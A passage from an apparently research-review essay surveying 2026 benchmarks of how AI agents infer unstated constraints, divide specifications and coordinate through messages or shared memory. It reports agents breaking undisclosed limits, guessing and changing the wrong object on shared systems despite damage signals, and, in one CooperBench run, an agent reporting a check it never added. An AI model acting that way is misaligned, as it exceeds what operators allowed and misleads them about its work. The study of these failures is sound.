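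The ambiguous constraints are a fairer test of inference. In the meeting task, the ambiguous version still bans material that clearly contains secrets or credentials, but it tells the agent to decide whether it needs the readiness profile. The tool's description presents that profile as a normal part of submitting the work, so the agent has a reason to open it as well as a reason to hesitate. Across all the tasks, when the constraints were ambiguous, agents complied in 46.6% of runs.

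Pu and colleagues sort omissions by the results of repeated runs. They call an omission *benign* if every run succeeds, *divergent* if some runs succeed and others end differently, and *outcome-critical* if every run fails. They made 233 shortened instructions for tasks set in a simulated software company. Of these instructions, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks.

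Agents reliably filled in the missing information in only about 6% of cases. The share would probably be higher for ordinary omissions, because Pu and colleagues favoured removing information that a model had rated as important and hard to guess. Agents also seldom finished these tasks fully even with complete instructions, so some of the failures may reflect a lack of ability. The classification depends on which agents were tested, since a stronger model might infer something that a weaker one could not. The 54 divergent cases are the most relevant to an operator with several agents, because in each of them separate runs with the same instructions produced different outcomes, including at least one that the operator wanted.

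### Limits that an agent can find

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built scenarios in which agents could find the unstated limits, yet even the best model met all the requirements in only 48.3% of them. The scenarios mostly take place on a simulated iPhone. In one, a user wants to connect a colleague's AirPods so they can share a podcast, one earbud each. The phone is playing in stereo, with the volume weighted heavily to the right. An agent that only connects the AirPods has done what the user said, but each listener will hear only one channel, and the one with the left earbud will barely hear it. The agent also has to check the audio settings, combine the two channels, centre the balance, and restart the podcast if changing the settings paused it.

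The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met an average of 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures across all the models in which the agent could have found the information it needed. Some agents acted without looking around first, as an agent would if it merged Meridian's records without ever opening the legal-hold field. Others turned on a feature but not the settings it depended on, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary.

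Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so the 48.3% doesn't estimate how often agents miss such things in general. But because at least one model passed each scenario, the failures are evidence of missed inferences, unlike the zero in AM-Bench. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, GPT-5.1 passed 20.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. Giving models more time to think added about 1.5 percentage points for two of them and nothing for the rest, which suggests that the failures came mostly from what the agents looked at.

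An agent can therefore do better by looking in the right places. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a step in which a small model estimates, before any tool use, how far the user's literal question falls short of what the user needs. The estimate limits how many things the agent may look up. If someone asks where a colleague is, for instance, the agent might also check whether she is free to talk. On 100 such questions, the step raised a score for covering unstated needs by 0.07. It did not improve results on tests where the information was already in the context or where no tool could reach it.

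### When the gap is in plain view

The AM-Bench agents may have had no sign that a prohibition was missing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested gaps that an agent could see. They wrote 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches from a code repository or rolling back a release, with 32 versions of each. The versions differ in how clearly the text states the action, how precisely it identifies the object, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The files and tools stay the same. The least precise versions use a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit.

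A person would probably ask which object was meant, but the agents mostly guessed. Depending on the model and harness, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs. Vague references to the intended object were the main reason agents changed the wrong one.

Ji and colleagues also found that signs that an action could do a lot of damage barely made agents less likely to take it. This is worse than missing a prohibition that was never disclosed. An agent may have no way of knowing which old branch the operator means, but it can see that there are three and that a wrong deletion on a shared system can't be undone. On Meridian, two agents that guess separately could each delete a different table.

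### Wishes that depend on knowing the user

Some of a user's wishes are neither stated in the instruction nor implied by the general customs of a trade, but an agent could learn them from earlier work for the same person. *π-BENCH* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user works with the agent through 20 sessions. A task starts with a short request and has a list of hidden intents, such as a format the user settled on several sessions earlier.

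Each hidden intent ends up in one of three states. It is *completed* if the agent acts on it unprompted, *inferred* if the agent asks about it and the user answers, and *provided* if the user has to bring it up. The proactivity score is the share of hidden intents that the agent either completed or asked about. Suppose an agent on Meridian makes a backup unprompted and asks which address to keep, but the company has to tell it about legal holds and about not contacting customers. It completed or asked about two of the four intents, so its score is 50%.

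A second score, completeness, is the share of checklist items that the finished work satisfies. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity (67.0%), and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness (67.6%). The two scores can differ because the simulated user eventually supplies whatever the agent missed. Kimi K2.5 reached 61.6% on completeness but only 43.1% on proactivity. On tasks that involved handing over legal work, the models averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up actions.

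Three agents that work on Meridian until Friday don't have such a patient user, so they never learn what the company would have had to bring up in conversation. The proactivity score is therefore the better guide to how they would do alone. It still overstates how well they would do, because a question earns as much credit as an action and nobody may be there to answer.

To see how much the earlier sessions contributed, *π-BENCH* also compares results on the last task in a series with and without them. Removing the earlier sessions lowered proactivity by an average of 9.5 percentage points across three models, and from 78.5% to 64.9% for GPT-5.4. Completeness fell by only 2.5 points on average, presumably because the user filled the gaps. (GPT-5.4 also played the user and graded some of the work, which may have favoured it in the comparison between models, but less so in a comparison with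 itself.)

On Meridian, an agent with the record of an earlier merge could likewise keep the newest address without asking, while agents that started without that record would have to ask or guess.

### How often agents asked

In AM-Bench, agents asked the user for information or permission in 31.8% of runs with the goal missing, but in only 4.9% of runs with the constraints missing. The rates for the other incomplete versions were between 5.8% and 15.6%. This makes sense because an agent without a goal doesn't know what to do next, while an instruction without its constraints still seems complete.

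When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with something vague, such as "the file", agents often made a confident but wrong assumption. Deleting the detail entirely sometimes made it easier for them to notice that they needed to ask. Agents in AM-Bench also asked much more often about a missing goal than about an ambiguous one (31.8% against 13.2%).

Huang and colleagues never answered the agents' questions, so an agent that stopped to ask usually failed the task. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the full instruction. When the goal was missing, this raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6%, compared with an estimated 31.6% when the goal was ambiguous. When the constraints were missing, the rate rose only from zero to 3.2%. Even 3.2% is optimistic, because the estimate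 assumes a complete answer and ignores anything the agent opened before it asked.

GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished, without breaking any limit, in 112 of the 141 runs where the goal was missing. It asked a question in only 55 of those 112. In the other 57, the operator would have had unfinished work and no indication of what the agent needed.

How often a model asked questions depended on the harness. Across the six incomplete versions, DeepSeek's Pro model asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). An operator who runs one model in two products can't assume that it will ask about the same things in both.

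Agents do better when they get answers to their questions. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool to ask a simulated user questions, and the user answered only those about the missing information. They used tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved at least once in three tries with the full text. With one piece of information missing, the model solved 60.5% of tasks at least once in three tries without the tool and 73.7% with it. With two pieces missing, it solved 38.7% without the tool and 80.6% with it. The model may have done better with the tool when two pieces were missing because the larger gap was easier to notice, although the two figures come from different sets of instructions.

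GPT-5.2 asked too many questions in these tests, while Gemini models asked too few. Every question interrupts someone, but an interruption is minor compared with a mistake that can't be undone. The hard part is getting an agent to ask about limits it doesn't know exist. An operator can help by adding a general rule to the directive, such as "ask before opening anything that the task doesn't require", which covers some limits the operator forgets to list.

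### Different outcomes from one text

Huang and colleagues ran each combination three times, so their results also show how often separate instances given the same text reached the same outcome. With the full instruction, 85.0% of these groups of three runs had at least one success and 67.0% had three, so 18.0% had both successes and failures. With an ambiguous goal, 28.9% of groups had both.

That comparison is fairly even, because the success rates with an ambiguous goal (25.0%) and with the full text (76.5%) are about equally far from 50%, which leaves similar room for runs to differ. The results suggest that an unclear goal makes instances diverge as well as fail. They probably understate the divergence, since two runs that both fail may have done different things.

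The results for limits are more worrying. When the constraints were ambiguous, all three runs complied in 36.7% of groups and all three broke a limit in 44.4%. In the remaining 18.9%, at least one run complied while another, given the same text, didn't, so an operator who compared the logs might have spotted the problem. When the constraints were missing, the three runs had the same compliance result in 93.5% of groups, but this was mostly because all three broke a limit (91.5%) and rarely because all three complied (2.0%).

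Which agent is best can depend on how the operator plans to use the copies. Across the six incomplete versions, agents in Codex succeeded at least once in 36.1% of groups, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw, but NullClaw succeeded all three times more often (12.1% against 9.7%). An operator who starts three agents on separate copies of Meridian and can recognise the best result would therefore prefer Codex, while one who needs all three to succeed would prefer NullClaw.

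Even so, each agent worked alone from the same text, so one that discovered a private file in the meeting task had no other agent to warn. Experiments of this design tell an agent nothing about other agents. They can measure how well an agent matches the operator's intent and, with repeated runs, some agreement between instances, but they can't measure mutual awareness.

If three agents each independently ask about a missing constraint 4.9% of the time, at least one will ask in about 14% of jobs. The real figure is probably lower, because instances of one model tend to ask about the same tasks. Only the agent that asked would get the answer, unless someone passed it on.

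## Experiments that divide one specification between agents

Each agent in AM-Bench did the whole job. When each agent builds only one part of a product, a choice that would be harmless if one agent built the whole product can stop it from working. Researchers have studied this mostly with software, because they can join the parts and test the result.

### One class in two halves

In *The Specification Gap*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had pairs of AI agents write 51 small pieces of software called classes. A class combines stored data with functions, called methods, that work on it. A class for student marks might have one method that adds a student and another that calculates an average. A short piece of code called the constructor sets up the empty storage that all the methods use.

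The two agents in each pair wrote alternate methods of a class. Each knew which methods another developer was writing, but the two couldn't communicate. A program then joined their methods into one class and ran its tests. For comparison, a single agent wrote the whole class.

Chacón Sartori repeated this with four versions of each specification:

1. Full documentation describes each method, its unusual cases and the data it stores, with worked examples.
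2. The second version drops the examples.
3. The third has only short descriptions that don't name the stored data. "Add to the job_listings list" becomes "Publish positions".
4. The last has bare signatures, meaning the name of each method and its inputs.

To make clashes likely, Chacón Sartori told one agent in each pair to store collections as lists, which keep items in order, and the other to store them as dictionaries, which keep each item under a label. The pair also couldn't see the original constructor, while the single agent could.

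In the class for student marks, the first agent worked only from signatures and set up `scores` as an empty list. The second agent's method treats `scores` as a dictionary and stores each mark under the student and course together, as in `scores[("Ana", "maths")] = 94`. A list allows only whole-number positions, so the program stops with an error. Each half makes sense by itself, but the combined class failed all 31 tests.

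The first agent's method for adding a student also didn't match the signature, which had three inputs (name, grade and major). The method took two, an identifier and a name. A call with all three would have failed whether the agents stored the data in a list or a dictionary.

Something similar could happen on Meridian if the agent that finds duplicates passes them on in pairs but the merging agent expects one group per customer. One customer's three records could then arrive as two pairs, which the merging agent might treat as two customers.

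The table gives the average percentage of tests passed, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model.

| What the agents received | Single agent | Divided pair |
|---|---|---|
| Full documentation | 88.6 | 58.2 |
| Documentation without examples | 77.8 | 43.0 |
| Short descriptions | 66.0 | 36.5 |
| Bare signatures | 55.8 | 24.6 |

Chacón Sartori concludes that specifications coordinate agents. The table supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the single agent had nobody to coordinate with, yet it lost almost as many points as the pair when full documentation was reduced to bare signatures (32.8 against 33.6). The proportions give more support, since the pair passed about two-thirds as many tests as the single agent with full documentation and only 44% as many with bare signatures.

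The pair lost the most, 15.2 points, when the worked examples were removed, even though the text still named the lists and dictionaries. Removing those names as well lowered the score by another 6.5 points. An example may help so much because it shows the exact form of the stored data, including the labels inside it. The Meridian company could likewise put two duplicate records in the directive and show the merged record it wants.

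With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the gap between the single agent and the pair was similar, at 25.5 to 38.8 points depending on the level of detail. Both models come from one company and are well behind the current ones, so the gap may be a different size for newer agents.

### What the gap measures

The pair had two disadvantages, since its members had to make compatible choices and couldn't see the constructor. Chacón Sartori separated these in a further experiment on 50 classes, showing the constructor to some pairs and hiding it from some single agents. These are the average percentages of tests passed across all four levels of detail:

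| | Constructor visible | Constructor hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.3 | 61.1 |
| Divided pair | 56.6 | 41.2 |

When the constructor was visible, dividing the work between two agents lowered the score by about 16 points (from 72.3 to 56.6), which Chacón Sartori calls the "coordination cost". Hiding the constructor from a single agent lowered the score by about 11 points (from 72.3 to 61.1), which is the effect of missing information. Pairs without the constructor scored 31 points lower than single agents with it. The remaining 4 points arise because hiding the constructor lowered the pairs' scores more than the single agents' scores.

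However, the pairs that could see the constructor still had their opposing instructions. An agent might see a constructor that sets up a dictionary, be told to keep it exactly as provided, and also be told to store collections as lists. The opposing instructions could therefore have caused the 16-point loss, although Chacón Sartori argues that they couldn't have, because the loss persisted when both agents had the same constructor. Testing this would require a pair without opposing instructions, which the experiment didn't include.

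The 16 points therefore measure the loss from dividing the specification when someone has told the agents to work in incompatible ways. Such conflicts can happen in practice, for example if one Meridian agent inherits standing instructions from the billing department and another from marketing. But the figure is a poor estimate of how often agents with the same instructions would make incompatible choices on their own.

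### Repair by one reader

Chacón Sartori also tested whether a third agent could fix the resulting problems. For 53 classes, two agents with opposing instructions wrote code from only the signatures, and a merging agent then combined their work. Some merging agents received the full documentation and others only the signatures. Some also received a conflict report from a program that compares the two halves and identifies mismatches, such as one half using a list where the other uses a dictionary.

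When the merging agent had only the signatures, its classes passed 52.7% of tests, with or without the conflict report. When it had the full documentation, they passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent working from that documentation (88.3%). Adding the report to the documentation lowered the figure to 82.3%.

A conflict report on the student class shows that the halves disagree about `students`, but not which half is right. Adding the report to the signatures reduced the number of tests passed for that class from 14 to 2. The average over all the classes didn't change, so the report must have helped with some others.

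The program was more useful for flagging likely failures than for fixing them. In the main experiment, 29 of the 30 pairs it flagged at the level of bare signatures (97%) failed, meaning that their class passed fewer than half its tests. This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because 43 of all 51 pairs failed at that level, so a program that flagged every pair would have been right 84% of the time.

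Chacón Sartori calls the full specification sufficient for recovery. It was enough to produce a working class, but the merging agent was one agent with the whole text, and it could have rewritten the class without using either half. Its scores are consistent with such a rewrite, since it did about as well as a single agent with the full documentation, and with bare signatures it came close to the single agent's 55.8% in the main experiment.

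The original two agents never received the fuller text, and the repair did not change how they understood the task. This suggests that operators should have one well-informed agent assemble the parts. The evidence on whether a fuller text helps two separate agents choose alike comes from the main experiment, where even full documentation left the pair at 58.2%.

### Agents with no instruction to differ

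Agents without opposing instructions seem to do much better, at least when they have a plan. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, had groups of three agents build whole software projects from written specifications. A lead agent first divided each project into modules and listed the functions each module would provide to the others. In one arrangement, the three agents then worked in isolation, and a manager combined their code step by step, testing as it went.

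With Claude Opus 4.8, the isolated agents' projects passed 68% of tests on one set of specifications, compared with 71% for a single agent. On another set, the isolated agents' projects passed 66% and the single agent's passed 65%. Differences this small could be chance. Results for other models were mixed. When the work was divided, the pass rate on the first set fell from 51% to 42% with GLM-5.2 and rose from 59% to 62% with Claude Opus 4.6.

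Dividing a task between agents can even improve the result. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager agent and several isolated engineer agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team scored 59.1% on building Python libraries, against 53.1% for the single agent, and 63.3% against 57.2% on reproducing research papers. On the libraries, the team took more than twice as long and cost about four times as much.

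Their manager provided much of the coordination that the pairs in *The Specification Gap* lacked. It worked out the dependencies between parts and assigned each part only after the parts it relied on were finished and merged. An engineer could then read the finished code instead of guessing what it would look like. These results don't show that isolated agents naturally arrive at compatible designs, because the manager had settled many of the decisions or ordered them so that guessing was unnecessary.

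Still, agents probably clash less when they aren't told to differ, because they tend to make the same choices. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), many agents each wrote the same program from the same specification, and their failures were concentrated in two of the specification's many conditions. There, many agents calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the first circle is enormous. Two agents that shared this mistake could write halves of the program that fit together but give the wrong answer.

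### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Parts can also clash when each is correct on its own. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives the example of a service that looks up prices in a database. One agent speeds it up by storing copies of prices it has already looked up, and makes the existing update function discard the old copy whenever a price changes. Another agent, working at the same time, adds a bulk update that writes directly to the database. If a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the service keeps returning the stored 100. The two changes touch different lines, so they merge without a conflict.

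Their benchmark, STALE, counts a case as interference when at least one test passes with each change alone but fails with both. The researchers first looked for interference in the history of Django, a widely used framework for building websites. They took pairs of past pull requests, proposed changes that other developers review before accepting. Two agents started from the same version of the code, and each made one of the changes without seeing the other's work. In 834 runs on 417 pairs, the researchers found one case of interference.

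The researchers saw more apparent interference with an earlier version of the grading. It ran each change alone against only its own tests, but ran the combined code against both sets. If one change on its own broke a test for the other, the failure appeared only in the combined run and looked like interference. Nearly all the apparent cases disappeared once the researchers ran every test in every condition and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

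They then built tasks from 12 real Django functions. A script renamed a function, added a required input or changed the form of its result, while GPT-5.5 wrote new code that called the function without seeing the change. In one task, GPT-5.5 correctly called `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits, but the script had renamed it. The two changes interfered in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

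The two rates differ so much because the researchers chose the pairs in opposite ways. The Django changes had all been developed and reviewed, so people had probably removed any incompatibility before accepting them. The researchers also kept only pairs whose original changes merged without a textual conflict, which excluded about 36% of the candidates in one batch. They treated two changes as potentially related if both edited the same file, although such changes are often unrelated.

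Failure was almost inevitable in the constructed tasks because the script broke the function that the agent had to call, and the agent had no way to find out. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 also had no interference in 72 runs on the most closely connected Django pairs.

The low rate suggests that parallel agents seldom interfere when experienced developers have already made their tasks compatible. Even for such tasks, the true rate may be somewhat higher, because the researchers count interference only when both agents solved their own tasks but divide the one case they found by all 834 runs. The high rate shows that when one agent changes something another relies on, testing each part separately won't reveal the conflict. Xia and colleagues say that the constructed rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday work. The pairs also don't come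 from one directive, and parts of a single job like Meridian may depend on each other more than two separate improvements to Django do.

Records of agents' work before review would give a better estimate, but so far they cover only textual conflicts, where version-control software can't combine two changes automatically. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) replayed merges of 716 pairs of agent-written pull requests open at the same time and found conflicts in 19.8% of pairs from the same agent product and 41.7% of pairs from different products.

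A follow-up by the same researchers, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), weakens the evidence that mixing products doubles the rate of conflicts. They compared the two kinds of pair within the same 60 projects and found conflicts in 28.3% and 43.3%, a difference that could be chance. In 79 of the 167 conflicts, the two agents had edited no file in common. Those conflicts appear to come from changes that started from different versions of the project, so they are weak evidence of how the agents read their instructions. Neither study would detect an error like the price that stays at 100.

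In the constructed Django tasks, a message describing the other change prevented most of the failures. When the agent received this message before it started, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded. In some of the failed runs, the agent edited the altered function and caused a textual conflict. The researchers generated each message from the script, so it was complete, accurate and about a finished change. By contrast, agents that exchange messages while they work have to notice that a change matters to another agent and describe it before it is final.

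### Writing the shared decisions down first

Setting written interfaces before coding begins can prevent some of these failures. In CodeTeam (Wang et al., 2026), a system that builds software from a description, no agent writes code until a design lists every file, its owner and the functions it offers to other files. In the paper's example, one file must provide a function that takes a user's identifier as text and returns a record of type User. An agent that needs the function reads its entry in the design instead of the other agent's code.

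Large projects are still difficult. Lin, Zhao and Shi (2026), in *Contract-Coding*, had agents work in parallel from a written contract on five projects. On the largest, a game with 15 to 25 files, the success rate was 47%, compared with 30% for OpenHands, a general coding agent, and 63% for Google's Gemini Studio. The researchers attribute their system's drop to the difficulty of joining so many connected files without feedback along the way.

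Agents also depart from what they have agreed in writing. In another arrangement that Xue and colleagues tested, each agent recorded the names, inputs and results of the functions it would provide, and the harness compared its finished code with that record. With Claude Opus 4.6, the harness found at least one mismatch in 54% of projects. It rejected the code, and the agent had to correct either the code or the record. Teams that worked this way passed 8.5% more tests on average than isolated teams with a manager, but they also shared a workspace and their findings about the code, so the written records may account for only part of the difference.

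This kind of check can find a missing function or a wrong input. It wouldn't find the price that stays at 100, because both functions have the right names and inputs. To catch that error, someone would have to write down the rule that every price change must discard the old copy, and no such rule existed until the first agent decided to keep copies. Agents often make decisions like this partway through a job. In 62% of the projects, an agent revised a recorded interface after work had begun, and the harness had to notify the agents that depended on it.

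## Experiments that let agents exchange messages or share files

A message tool or a shared file lets an agent tell the others about decisions it makes partway through a job. The agents may still understand the task differently, because the others have to read the message and adjust their own work.

### Pairs of agents with a message tool

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks from 12 open-source software libraries. Both agents started from the same code, and each had to add one feature without seeing the description of its partner's. The researchers showed that the two features were compatible in every task by writing code that contained both and passed every test. But the features often affected the same lines, and their reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks.

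Each agent worked in its own copy of the code and could send its partner a message at any time. The harness added each message to the partner's context at the partner's next step. When both agents finished, software merged their changes, and a small model resolved trivial conflicts such as different indentation. The pair succeeded if the merged code passed the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents did much worse than a single agent assigned both features. GPT-5 succeeded on 315 tasks (48%) alone and 183 (28%) in pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 307 (47%) alone and 168 (26%) in pairs. Both models are about a year old, so the gap may be different for current models.

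Success fell further with larger groups, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four, in a small test on 46 tasks. We would expect some decline if each new agent brings another feature that has to work. But if the features succeeded or failed independently, groups of four would have succeeded about 47% of the time (0.686²), so the extra agents seem to have interfered with each other's work.

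Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without the message tool to measure its effect. GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 27.9% of tasks either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs succeeded on 27.3% without messages and 25.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The messages did help agents avoid editing the same lines. When the researchers merged the code without any tidying up, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without. Pairs also had fewer conflicts if one agent sent a plan in its first turn (29.4%, against 51.5% for other pairs). But the tidying up fixed many of those conflicts anyway, and such messages mostly couldn't prevent the problems that remained. In one case, two agents divided up the lines of a file but never discussed which values their code should use, and the combined program failed. Two Meridian agents could similarly agree on who merges which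 customers and never mention addresses.

The prompt may be partly responsible. It told the agents that they must prevent merge conflicts and should give each other exact line ranges, but it said much less about agreeing on what the combined code should do. Agents with different instructions might have had more useful conversations.

### Plans that a partner received and did not use

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it weren't doing it. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. In the other 26%, the conversation broke down, for example when an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and got no answer.

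In one of these runs, two agents told each other their plans and still failed. Agent A said it would change `prompts.py` and call `get_global_filters()`, a function that agent B was going to provide. B said exactly where it would insert `GLOBAL_FILTERS`. Although each agent had the other's plan in its context, A wrote its part as though B's code would not exist, and the merge failed.

The three Meridian agents announced different address rules, but none had said it would use another's. Here A named B's function and said it would call it, then did not, so A's message was poor evidence of what A would do.

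In another run, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported adding it, but the merged code didn't contain it. An agent with a joint persistent goal would have had to tell its partner that it had dropped the check. The partner couldn't verify the report because it had no access to the other agent's copy of the code. Khatua and colleagues suggest that such isolation suits current models badly because developers train them to accept claims only with evidence, but they haven't tested this explanation.

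Fifty runs is a small sample, and the causes depend on the reviewers' judgement. The review also covered only failures, so it doesn't show how often pairs ignored a plan and still succeeded. In some successful runs, both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what, or one offered two fully worked-out plans and the other picked one, but such exchanges were rare.

### Two requirements from two people

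Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested newer models on ParallACT, their benchmark of 155 paired coding tasks. The two requirements in a pair are meant to come from different people who don't know about each other. In the 70 *complementary* pairs, each agent builds something the other's part needs, so they have to agree on how the parts connect. In the 85 *contradictory* pairs, both agents have to change the same code. Combining two separate solutions fails, but one version can satisfy both people.

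One contradictory pair of requests concerns a function that checks whether text is a valid variable name. One person wants it to reject accented letters and the words True, False and None. Another wants an option to accept dotted names such as `foo.bar`. A short function can do both, but when Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked separately, one rewrote the rules without adding the option and the other added the option to the old rules. Each version passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed both sets.

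The table gives the percentage of tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requirements. The model attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. When agents worked in parallel, the researchers tried three ways of merging their code and counted a success if any of the three ways worked.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62 | 86 |
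| Two agents, neither aware of the other | 16 | 57 |
| Two agents that know of each other but have no channel | 26 | 60 |
| Messages through a shared file | 20 | 63 |
| Messages at set points, through a shared file | 22 | 71 |
| Messages at set points, through separate inboxes | 32 | 77 |
| Messages, with the partner's requirement supplied | 56 | 83 |
| One agent after the other | 54 | 77 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58 | 77 |

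Little of the loss on contradictory pairs came from agents being unable to write the code. In a further experiment, each agent could run the tests for its own requirement as it worked. Each agent's code then passed its own tests in 98% of runs, but the combined code passed both sets in 38%.

Neither knowing that another agent existed nor exchanging messages through a shared file made a significant difference. Agents with separate inboxes and set points for exchanging messages did significantly better than unaware agents on contradictory pairs (32% against 16%), but that is one positive result among many comparisons. Three smaller models, each run in two harnesses, provide firmer evidence. Compared with awareness alone, messages through a shared file raised their average success from 19% to 24% on contradictory pairs and from 58% to 66% on complementary ones. Messages therefore seem to help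 somewhat, but most attempts at contradictory pairs still failed.

Much more of the gap closed when each agent also received its partner's requirement. Mediratta and colleagues included this condition to separate the effect of not knowing the partner's task from the effect of using the channel poorly. However, the prompts also differed in other ways. With the ordinary prompts, an agent learned only that another was working on "a related requirement". With the fuller prompt, agents also learned that the two sets of changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterward, and they received a command that waits for a message. The improvement could have come from any of these differences.

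This also matters for the lower figures. An agent that doesn't know its work will be merged with its partner's has little reason to delay its own task for a joint result, so some of what looks like poor communication may be agents doing what their prompts asked.

### Taking turns

Agents also did much better when one started from the other's finished code. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's success on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54%, at about the same cost as working in parallel. The rise on complementary pairs, from 57% to 77%, could be due to chance. The second agent could read finished code instead of having to interpret a plan, much as the message in the constructed Django tasks described a finished change. Giving both agents a second turn cost considerably more and didn't clearly help.

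Agents removed more of each other's work when they could also see the history of edits, although Mediratta and colleagues had expected them to preserve more. The share of handoffs in which an agent removed at least half of what its predecessor had just added rose from 15% to 30%. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own requirement.

This mistake was easy to make because the prompt instructed the new agent to continue another agent's work on the code, but didn't mention that the other agent had been doing something else. The new agent could see from the history what its predecessor had done, but had to guess why. On Meridian, an agent that finds a group of unmerged duplicates might similarly conclude that its predecessor had overlooked them, and merge records that are under legal hold.

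### What carries over to a single operator

Each agent in these pairs answers to its own operator, so it can do exactly what that operator wants and still ruin the combined program. A single operator wants the whole job done and can put both requirements in the directive. The researchers also kept only pairs that needed coordination. For both reasons, the 16% figure doesn't estimate how often agents working from one directive would succeed. The ways agents fail, such as misreading the purpose of someone else's edits, are more likely to carry over.

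In the orchestrator setup, which comes closest to dividing one directive among subagents, one agent received both requirements and had to give each to a separate subagent without writing any code itself. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 58% of contradictory pairs as an orchestrator, compared with 62% when it did all the work, and on 77% of complementary pairs, compared with 86%. These differences are only two and three tasks, so they could easily be due to chance. But the smaller models' success rates fell further, from 60% to 46% and from 72% to 59%.

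We can't tell from these results how well the subagents understood each other. The orchestrator could start them together or one after the other and decide how much to tell each about the other's work, so it may have succeeded by settling the shared decisions itself or by letting one subagent build on the other's finished code. Either would be a good way to run the Meridian job, provided the orchestrator passes on what it knows. The experiment also included no unwritten wishes, since the orchestrator had both requirements in writing.

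### A stored result from an unknown partner

The agents in one experiment worked together successfully without being told they had partners. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, ran four instances of one model at a time on short arithmetic problems. Each instance could save values in a store under names it chose, list the names and read the values back. The researchers described the store in the instructions as a place to keep intermediate work, without saying that all four instances shared it.

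Two of the four agents each had half of the same problem. In a run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent A had to add up the digits of 659838, call the result C_A, and report C_A times C_B. Agent B had to add up the digits of 861298, call the result C_B, and report the same product. Neither agent had the other's number.

Both agents checked the store and found it empty. A saved 39 as C_A, and B saved 34 as C_B. Each then listed the store again, read the other's value and submitted the correct answer, 1,326. A reader of the log would think they had divided the work.

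GPT-6 Astra did this reliably. In one version of the experiment, both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs when they shared a store, but in none of 50 when each had a private store and identical instructions. Another researcher independently rebuilt the experiment and got 47 and none. The shared store therefore made the joint answers possible.

Whether agents read each other's values depended largely on an ordinary instruction in the prompt, "check your workspace again before submitting". An agent read a value written by another in all 50 runs with that instruction and in one of 50 without it. The rebuilt experiment gave the same two figures.

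### Why the researchers do not infer intent

Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish reading another agent's result, being influenced by it, and writing a result so that another agent will read it. They counted the reading directly and used the private store to show influence, but they don't claim that the agents wrote for one another.

One of their reasons is that at least one of the two GPT-6 Astra agents saved its half in all 50 runs, whether the store was shared or private. Without the instruction to check again, at least one did so in 28 of 50 runs with a shared store and 27 with a private one. This looks like an agent keeping its own notes, but it is weaker evidence against intent than it may seem. The prompts were identical and no agent could tell which kind of store it had, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have written to a private store just as often.

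The agents' written reasoning is more informative, though it may be an incomplete account of their reasons. In the main study, 381 agents had half a problem and read another agent's value. Of these, 21 mentioned another party, such as a "worker" who might have saved the missing number. None of the 100 that ran on GPT-6 Astra did. Nearly all of the 21 mentioned the other party before any entry from another agent had appeared in their context, so the idea probably came from the wording of the task. The problem names the missing value C_A, so an agent that needs it looks for something with that name.

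To show that A intended to help B, researchers would have to vary what A could know about B and see whether A's decisions changed. A might save its half more often if it learned that someone needed it, or correct the saved value after finding a mistake. Abrahamsson and colleagues leave such an experiment for later. Until someone runs it, the log would also fit two agents that each habitually saved results and checked the store. In Bratman's terms, their subplans meshed, but nothing shows that either agent intended this, and neither had been told that it had a partner.

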